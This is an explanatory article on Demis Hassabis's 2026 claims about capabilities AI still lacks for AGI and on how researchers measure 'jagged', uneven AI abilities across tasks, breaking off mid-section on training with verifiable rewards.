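# Jagged intelligence and the capabilities Demis Hassabis says AI still lacks for AGI

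## What Hassabis said in 2026 and what his terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Demis Hassabis, who cofounded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, has worked towards it for most of his career. In January 2026 he said it was five to ten years away. In May he expected it in 2030, "either plus or minus a year", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026). By October he expected it in 2028 or 2029, as 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported. He was also definite that current systems fall short. Aperture's Chinese-language summary, *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), lists four gaps from his interview with the newsletter The Rundown, dated 26 May: world physics, memory, consistency and continual learning.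 Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from experience after release, without losing what was learned before.

A lack of consistency is also called jagged intelligence, meaning that a system performs at expert level on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. Hassabis gave a full account of it in December 2025 on DeepMind's own podcast, in a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry (transcribed by the website Versolexis). Fry pointed out that models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, while making basic mistakes in high-school maths. Hassabis agreed, and added that a chatbot could fail a simple logic problem if someone posed it in a certain way, and that these systems could not yet play a decent game of chess. He put their best work at "maybe even like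 PhD level" and their worst at "not even high school level".

In remarks quoted by the newsletter The AI Corner, he also described a model playing chess that considers a move, recognises it as a blunder, fails to find anything better and plays it anyway. Unlike most beginners who blunder, this model had identified the danger. A chess position typically offers about thirty legal moves, so the model probably failed to find a better one because it stopped searching too soon.

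Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video game developer, then a neuroscientist. According to the introduction to a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), his doctoral research found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region on which memory depends, had lost the ability to construct a rich imagined scene as well as their memories of the past. The capabilities he says machines lack look a good deal like what he has spent his life on (memory, simulated worlds, thinking several moves ahead). He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned him and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

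Hassabis was still running Google DeepMind when he made the May statements. He stepped down as CEO on 5 August 2026, as *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that day. According to the memos to staff from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he hands day-to-day operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, becomes chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" now that AGI felt close.

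Hassabis remains an Alphabet executive, and his employer has an interest in what people believe about AGI, though it is hard to say which beliefs would benefit it most. Predicting an early date helps to attract money and talent. Listing unsolved research problems also helps, because Alphabet advertises the depth of its research. Hassabis told Fry that if more scientific innovations are needed, he would bet on his own laboratory to make them.

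### How a current model is made and used

Training a large language model such as Google's Gemini means adjusting a huge set of numbers called weights. The model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text, image, sound or video; a text token is often a word or part of one. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Over trillions of tokens, the model reduces this penalty by picking up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Hassabis describes the result as the internet's store of human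 knowledge, compressed into something that can generalise.

The next stage, post-training, relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model tries things, and training makes whatever earns a reward more likely. In the Stanford conversation (the transcript is machine-made and lightly edited), Hassabis gives the example of Pong, the 1970s game with two bats and a ball. DeepMind's early system received only the 20,000 pixels on the screen, with no information about where the ball was or how the game worked. It kept losing 21–0 for what felt to him like six months, though he says it may have been two. When every way of playing loses by the same score, reinforcement learning has little basis for favoring one move over another. Then the system won a point, perhaps by luck, and improved until it was winning whole games.

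A language model's reward can come from people who mark its answers as good or bad. Hassabis suspects that these judgments are one way, though a very narrow one, that a system trained on text gets some grounding in the real world. In programming and mathematics, an automatic check can do the marking, such as a test suite that runs the code or a proof checker that goes through the proof. This kind of training signal is called a verifiable reward. It is inexpensive, and a model can receive it on many problems without a person marking each answer. Hassabis told Fry that in these two fields, where someone can verify the answer, the supply of training data is in some sense unlimited. There is no comparable automatic check for judging, for example, whether a ten-year plan was wise.

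A model's weights normally stay fixed once the company releases it after post-training. Hassabis calls the ability to keep learning after release a critical missing piece, since people go on learning once they are out in the world. Apart from what training left in its weights, a released model can take into account only what is in its context window, which holds the tokens it can consider at one time, such as the user's question, any attached documents and its own earlier replies. It can look up a fact on the web and use it well, yet have no trace of it in the next conversation. Kantrowitz (2026), the journalist who interviewed Hassabis at Davos in January, called this a "goldfish brain" in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*.

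Engineers can partly get round this by storing notes outside the weights and putting the relevant ones back into the context window when needed. This is what "memory" means in these systems, and it differs from continual learning because the notes don't change the model. Google had just released a feature called Personal Intelligence when Hassabis spoke to Kantrowitz. He called it "baby steps" because it puts personal data in the context window, and he wants a deeper method by which experience changes the model itself. He said that technique "has not been cracked yet".

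Hassabis also refers repeatedly to two things current systems do: "thinking" and acting as agents. A model that thinks writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often give a better answer. In December Hassabis estimated that models were perhaps halfway to using thinking time well, for instance to double-check their output with tools. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Agents usually run inside a "harness", ordinary software that coordinates one or more models and keeps them on task. At its I/O developer conference in May 2026, Google showed how its Antigravity 2.0 product could build a computer operating system on its own for less than $1,000, a job that Semafor compared to months of work for teams of engineers.

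Fry asked Hassabis whether a system that computes probabilities must also have a measure of its own certainty. He answered that the probability of the next token is different from confidence in a whole statement. For example, a model asked for the date of a battle may have high confidence in the year and still give a low probability to the first word of its answer, because "The", "It" and "In" would all do. Or it may have no information about the year, but once it has written "the battle took place in 14", a digit has to follow, and some digit will be likely enough. Hassabis proposed that the model go back over what it was about to output. He said models at the time still sometimes forced themselves to answer when they shouldn't.

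### His definition of AGI

Hassabis has defined AGI in much the same way on every occasion. At Davos he called it "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", stressing the word "all". He said it would have to come up with conjectures as well as solve them, as mathematicians do. Beyond predicting how proteins fold, it would have to produce whole new theories, as Einstein did with general relativity. In art, it would have to start a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart did, rather than produce a pastiche of known styles. In addition to these cognitive abilities, he included physical intelligence, citing the athletes then at Davos, and said robotics was still "way off" that level.

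Hassabis says he measures machines against people because "the brain is the only existence proof we have" that general intelligence is possible. He said this in an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis also transcribed.

Kantrowitz objected that a system that could do everything on that list would surely count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed. Individual people, including Einstein and Feynman, have come up with new theories, so the ability is within the human range, even if it is rare. He reserves "superintelligence" for things no human brain can do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites. His reply works for each ability separately but less well for the whole set, since Einstein did not paint like Picasso and neither of them was an elite athlete. Hassabis seems to mean everything human brains have achieved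 between them, a standard no single person has ever met.

Others set a lower bar for AGI. Fast Company Middle East defines it as AI at least on a par with human thinking "across an array of domains", so a system could qualify even if it were weak in a few. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had told Kantrowitz that the term was under-defined and that he wished everybody could agree the field had already "whooshed by" it. Hassabis flatly rejected this and said that AGI should not become a marketing term.

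Whether a jagged system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. Suppose a system scores 99 out of 100 on nine abilities and 20 on a tenth. Its average is 91, so it might well meet a definition that asks for broadly human-level performance. It fails Hassabis's definition because only the lowest score counts, and further success in mathematics would not change that. He made roughly this point to Kantrowitz about the Erdős problems, a well-known collection of open questions in mathematics that AI systems had begun to solve. He considered this good work but still far from true invention.

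This is also the background to his most repeated line of the year. He closed the I/O keynote by saying that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", as TokenFeed (2026) quotes it. At Stanford the same week, he explained that by "singularity" he means the era in and around the arrival of AGI, and that he said "foothills" because a lot of work remains. This is a milder meaning than the one many writers give the word, which is a runaway process in which machines improve themselves faster than anyone can follow. His evidence was that agents had begun to be useful, coding was starting to work properly and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* he admitted that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", chosen to make governments and economists prepare. The remark is a claim about how near AGI is,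 and it is consistent with saying that some capabilities are still missing.

### The gaps he named, occasion by occasion

That list varies from one appearance to the next, and so does the quality of the record. The December podcast, which TeamDay's *Demis Hassabis* dates to the 16th, and the Davos interview are available in his own words. Aperture and Summify's *How to Build the Future* summarize his spring interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. A machine-written summary, digifella's *Demis Hassabis on AGI’s Imminent Arrival and AI’s Scientific Transformation* (2026), covers his session at I/O with Mike Allen of Axios. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), covers his June talk at the Cannes advertising festival.

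| Occasion | What he named as missing or still needed | Record |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind podcast, December 2025 | Continual learning; consistency; better use of thinking time; knowing when it is unsure; accurate physics | Transcript, Versolexis |
| Davos, January 2026 | Continual learning; memory; more efficient context windows; long-term reasoning and planning; also world models, creativity and physical skill | Edited interview, Kantrowitz |
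| Y Combinator, spring 2026 | Continual learning; memory; long-term reasoning | Summaries, Aperture (in Chinese) and Summify |
| On stage at Google I/O, May 2026 | Creative insight of the kind his "Einstein test" asks for | Machine summary, digifella |
| Interview after the I/O keynote, May 2026 | Understanding the physical world; planning in images | Article with quotations, Semafor |
| The Rundown, 26 May 2026 | Continual learning; memory; consistency; world physics | Summary in Chinese, Aperture |
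| Stanford, recorded in May, published in June 2026 | No list | Machine transcript, McDowell |
| Cannes, June 2026 | Understanding the physical world | Report in Chinese, 凤凰网 |

Hassabis includes continual learning every time he lists several gaps, and Stellar Moments' summary of an undated Bloomberg interview includes it too. Memory is missing from his December list but appears in all three of the longer lists from 2026. Fortune (2026), reporting from Davos, also lists memory and continual learning, along with improved reasoning and planning.

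The gaps Hassabis lists vary between interviews. Consistency was the first one he raised with Fry, but it is absent from the list he gave Kantrowitz and from the summaries of the Y Combinator interview, and it returns in late May. Planning was prominent at Davos and in the Y Combinator interview but is missing from the four items in The Rundown. The compiler of the Aperture page wonders whether Hassabis had reordered his priorities. He may have, but a change of emphasis between two interviews is weak evidence for that, especially when reported secondhand. His own account of how the gaps connect suggests a simpler explanation. At Davos he said that AI needs a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, to plan over long periods in the real world. His example was a person who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. If planning depends on a world model, then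 naming "world physics" already covers part of the planning problem.

Creativity is central to Hassabis's definition of AGI, but it is missing from the short lists of 2026 that Aperture records. In its account of the Bloomberg interview, Stellar Moments calls creativity "the big one" and quotes him as saying that finding the right question is often much harder than finding the answer. The short lists may cover only what engineers are working on now, with creativity expected to follow.

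At Stanford he did not list the missing capabilities, saying only that "we can see what extra things are needed" and that the leading laboratories were working on them. He is openly uncertain whether they require new ideas. At Davos he leaned towards needing "one or two more big breakthroughs", and in the Y Combinator interview he put the odds at 50/50. In either case he expects today's large models to be a key component of AGI. He disagrees on this with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who he says considers them a dead end.

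Hassabis takes the brain as his standard, so he counts as gaps the things that people do and models don't. Any such list has a weakness, because a machine may not have to do the same things to reach the same results, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. He seems aware of this. When he told Semafor that an AGI may have to plan in pictures, as people do, he added, "We'll see if AIs need to or can get around it." He guessed that they will need to.

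## How uneven ability is measured

The word "jagged" came into the discussion of AI through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of management consultants that Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first posted in September 2023. The paper uses the word to describe the boundary between tasks where AI help improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse, even though the tasks on both sides look about equally hard.

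Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to develop and market a new product in 18 steps. Consultants with AI finished 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The other task was a business case whose answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. The researchers designed this case so that the AI would get it wrong, so the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The paper appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard (2026).

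That study measured people working with a model, whereas the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word "jagged" to the model itself. On 25 July 2024 he used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post to describe the odd fact that leading models could solve complex maths problems but still fail at very easy ones, such as deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied three minutes later with a link to the paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks the paper probably inspired Karpathy.

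People now use the word "jaggedness" quite loosely. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects several senses, including larger models doing worse on certain tests and extra reasoning steps lowering accuracy. Hassabis mostly means unevenness across tasks, and sometimes across different wordings of one task. Nearly all measurements so far cover unevenness across tasks.

### A score out of 100

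To measure uneven ability, researchers need a list of abilities and a human standard for each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and checking which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at one test tend to be good at another, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, and split the points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) are worth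 2 each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules are worth 1 each. Anyone can give a model the tasks and grade its answers by hand.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
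| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are old, so their totals are a poor guide to AI in December 2026. But the mathematics score would be the same today, whatever theorems AI has proved since, because the domain stops at calculus and GPT-5 already had all 10 points.

The zeros for memory storage depend partly on what the graders accept. A typical task is to name someone the model met yesterday. A product that keeps notes or has a very large context window might answer correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another, and warn against mistaking them for the real ability. A more lenient grader might well have given a few points for them.

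### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), is lenient in that it measures what a system can do and ignores how it does it. It starts from the same idea of AGI as Hassabis, whose cofounder Shane Legg is a coauthor.

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking. Executive functions include planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between tasks. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each use several of the building blocks at once.

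The testing protocol has three stages:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks to people, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system beats.

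The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no total score. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

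The paper's only profiles are three hypothetical examples, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google therefore opened a competition on Kaggle, its data-science site, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions, which Kelly announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

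zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes the set of simple turn-based games that won him and a partner the executive-functions prize. In one, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, put five days into a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but then added "I must finish what I started" and kept building. This closely resembles Hassabis's story of the chess model that recognises a blunder and plays it anyway.

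In another game, a simplified monster battle, the open model Qwen3-30B found the best matchup on its third turn, then spent about ten more turns retesting the worse ones. All five people who tried the games found them trivial. Five testers fall far short of the representative sample that DeepMind's protocol requires. Neither of these models was among the strongest, although zxsimon reports that some frontier models also had trouble. He doubts that a score on such games predicts performance at real work.

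The two frameworks cover Hassabis's list of gaps rather unevenly.

| Gap | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Part of memory storage | A faculty of its own |
| Memory | Storage and retrieval, 10 points each | A faculty of its own |
| Consistency | No score | No score; variation between attempts counts as uncertainty |
| Understanding the physical world | Judging whether a video is physically plausible, plus some common-sense questions | Intuitive physics, one part of problem solving |
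| Planning | 1 point | One part of executive functions |
| Knowing when it is unsure | Avoiding made-up answers, 4 points | Confidence calibration, one part of metacognition |
| Creativity | Producing many ideas quickly | No separate score; forming hypotheses is one part of problem solving |
| Physical skill | Excluded | Motor control, one part of generation |

A framework can include planning and still miss most of what Hassabis means by it. The sample task from Hendrycks and colleagues is to plan a 14-day trip to three European cities, meeting a friend in Bucharest and using only certain direct flights. GPT-5 got the full point. Hassabis means plans that run for years while the world changes, and a model can be perfect at itineraries without being any good at those.

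Neither framework scores consistency. Burnell and colleagues note that a system can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task, and they treat this variation as noise around the estimate. A steady system and an erratic one could therefore have the same average and differ only in their error bars. Hassabis sees the variation itself as one of the things to fix.

Both human standards are also lower than Hassabis's. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people, and a sample of ordinary adults is unlikely to include an Einstein. A system could score 100 points, or beat the median in all ten faculties, without ever producing a new theory.

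### The choice of average

In a more extreme version of the earlier example, a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 90. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. The minimum is also 0. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the system is rated as close to AGI or far from it.

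The geometric mean has a quirk, which shows up as soon as the missing ability improves a little:

| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 50 |

Raising the weakest ability's score from 0 to 1 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 63. A completely missing ability therefore lowers the geometric mean severely, but a nearly useless one lowers it much less. Only the minimum score stays low until the weakness is gone.

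Hendrycks and colleagues add up their points, which amounts to an arithmetic mean. They acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights on similar grounds, because a system that scored 90% on speed would earn 9 points for it even if it could retain nothing from one session to the next.

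Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the minimum. The lower *p* is, the less a high score can make up for a low one. Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 58 on the arithmetic mean (a point above the published total) but 24 on this average, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7.

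Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. The model's zero for memory storage would normally make that mean zero, but the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Making that number ten times smaller would lower the geometric mean by about a fifth, so the 16 depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. The 24 depends on it much less and would fall only to about 22 with a true zero. Fourati supports the 24 with GPT-5's results of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but this is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ability scores are not on the same scale.

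Fourati then simulated a version of GPT-5 that differed only in having a memory storage score of 30. The arithmetic mean rose by only 3 points, to 61, while the geometric mean rose to about 55. By the geometric mean, the stricter measure, improving memory was worth far more effort than improving mathematics any further.

The choice of average makes no difference at the pass mark that Hendrycks and colleagues set, because they require 100 points for AGI and a system can only average 100 if every score is 100. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise reads the definition as requiring parity across the whole profile, which a jagged system lacks. The choice matters if someone lowers the bar to 90, say, or takes 57 points to mean that the field is more than halfway to AGI.

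The right rule also depends on the purpose. Coey points out in *On Jaggedness* that one correct proof settles a research problem, so the best performance is what counts there. A chatbot talking to vulnerable people should be judged by its worst performance, because a single failure can do terrible harm. Hassabis's definition uses the minimum, so an AI qualifies as AGI only when its weakest ability reaches human level. By then its strongest abilities will probably be far beyond that level, so the first AGI in his sense is likely to be superhuman at mathematics already.

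### Uneven compared with whom?

People's abilities are uneven too. Most people would fail the test that DeepMind offers as a sign of broad competence, which is to beat the median in all ten of its faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. The true share is higher, because people who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, but it must be below half.

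*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, accepts the point and builds it into its measure. It calls jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Its baseline is the average performance of a group of people on each task, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as that group counts as smooth. If the baseline were a language model, people would look jagged, because they can easily load a dishwasher but can't read a thousand pages in a minute.

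Jaggedness describes how a machine's profile of abilities compares with a human's, rather than a defect in the machine alone. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers from a jagged profile that a system is unintelligent or useless. It is a much weaker objection to Hassabis's argument, because he defines AGI by comparison with humans. A system that lacks an ability people have fails that comparison, however natural its profile may be for a machine. It fails even though individual people are also uneven, because his standard is the combined abilities of human brains. Whether anyone should care about meeting that standard remains open, and a company choosing software may have no reason to.

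### Whether the profiles are becoming smoother

Morris and colleagues summarize their comparison in a jaggedness index. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. They cap the result, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one enormous strength can't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these capped results across tasks. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above people on every task or equally far below them, so even a model that is terrible at everything can get a 0.

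The worked example uses two tasks. On AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 below. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the scores, or 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, which gives an index of 0.91. By this measure, the abilities of Google's models became much more even in one generation.

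Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and there are reasons not to rely on it. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25 out of 15 on the AIME, so it had almost no room left to improve. Gains on the other test would then lower the index whether or not the underlying abilities had evened out. Even a perfect score on both tests would give about 0.47, which counts as slightly jagged. The mathematics result is also relative to experts, while the puzzle result is relative to a more general group. If the mathematics result were compared with ordinary adults instead, that peak would be much higher, and so would the index.

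*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument that progress alone won't remove the unevenness. It represents knowledge as points scattered at random along a line, with the model guessing in between. Training a larger model adds points. Doubling their number halves the average gap and the typical error, but some gaps are still much longer than others. Users also land in the long gaps more often than they might expect, because long gaps take up more of the line. The gap around a random question is on average twice as long as the average gap. The argument depends on the scattering being random, though, and a developer who knows where the gaps are can add points there.

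*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and Rader, 2026) reviewed the record from 2023 to 2026 and found that AI had improved rapidly but its abilities remained uneven. AI had passed expert baselines in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and structured diagnosis. People still led in physical action, long-run reliability, learning from few examples and knowing what they don't know. The paper also listed "genuinely novel problems" as a human advantage, a claim that is already hard to defend in mathematics.

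The most detailed measured profiles of 2026 come from *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Cambridge. The team wanted to find the difficulty at which a system starts to fail, rather than the percentage of questions it gets right. They had a language model rate existing test questions from 0 to 5 on how much each demanded of 18 capabilities, then estimated each system's level from the questions it got right and wrong. Level 1 is meant to be within reach of most adults and level 5 of only a small minority, but the researchers set these levels by judgment and didn't test people.

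The 18 capabilities fall into four groups: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative ability. Three of these relate to the gaps Hassabis lists. Memory is one of those gaps. Executive control includes guiding behaviour towards a goal, which is close to planning, and understanding objects and space is part of understanding the physical world. The researchers profiled six AI systems and found that scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, which suggests that the unevenness comes from something the families share.

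## Why models that prove theorems still fail easy questions

Current models are strongest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems the company gave it. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*.

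One of these papers concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole conjecture, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

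Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it took months of expert guidance and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. They reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, that the code compiles, that it proves the standard form of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept it.

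The third result is only five pages long. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation (over the complex numbers) maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting that matters most for physics, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero subspace and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the model built its operator as a limit of operators that extend simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and it used a construction from OpenAI's October results. Human experts had twice announced the opposite answer,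 in 2013 and 2023. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof independently, and the proof passed three proof checkers (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

People posed all of these problems, but almost no one could solve them. Yet OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because of one sign error, the kind of mistake that loses a schoolchild a mark. The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

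Some of the contrast between theorems and easy questions comes from judging them by different standards. If the model fully solved 63% of 372 problems, it solved about 234, or only 6% of the 4,000. That is astonishing for problems that had defeated specialists, but a model that got 6% of easy questions wrong would seem faulty.

### The easy questions that models still get wrong

Many well-known examples of AI failing at simple things are out of date. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *GSM-Symbolic*, made 50 versions of each of 100 primary-school word problems by changing the names and numbers. Models generally did worse on the new versions, and much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. One problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit small, and several models subtracted those five. AI laboratories still used primary-school maths to show off new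 models at that time, according to a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. By autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra was scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The best models now do about as well as people on trick questions, too. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them worded to mislead. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The claim on its website that they beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out. The human average is uncertain because it comes from only nine people, so a gap of less than two points didn't mean much.

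Hassabis's remark that chatbots couldn't play a decent game of chess dates from December 2025, so it needs retesting before anyone applies it to current models. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. That score rules out a general weakness at unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show that the model plays chess well.

The best evidence that models still fail easy questions comes from Google DeepMind itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one seed question and three close variants. The seed question had to be easy to explain, easy to solve and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph that have no steam rising from them. In another, it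 must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies get these wrong.

The researchers tested 18 models and scored them in three ways. On single tries, the top five were right 96% to 98% of the time. On a lenient score, which requires one success in four within a family, all five reached 100%. On a strict score, which requires success all four times, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some smaller, faster models did far worse, and the lowest strict score among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic was 18.6%. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that none of Google's own models came first.

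Most of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one, so the drop alone doesn't show that models fall apart when the wording changes. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get all four versions of a question right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%. If it instead always fails the same 16 questions (3% of 544), each in a different family, it fails 16 of 136 families and gets a strict score of 88.2%. The strict score therefore barely distinguishes random mistakes from consistent failures on particular versions of a question. Finding out which fault a model has would require repeating each version many times.

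Either fault would count against a model by Hassabis's standard of consistency. People also slip on easy questions, so a fair comparison would use the strict score for them too, and they would probably score below 100%.

### How automatic checks train a model

The usual explanation for models' strength in mathematics is that they are trained with verifiable rewards. Developers collect many problems and pair each with a way to check attempts: a known final answer, a set of software tests or a theorem stated in Lean. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

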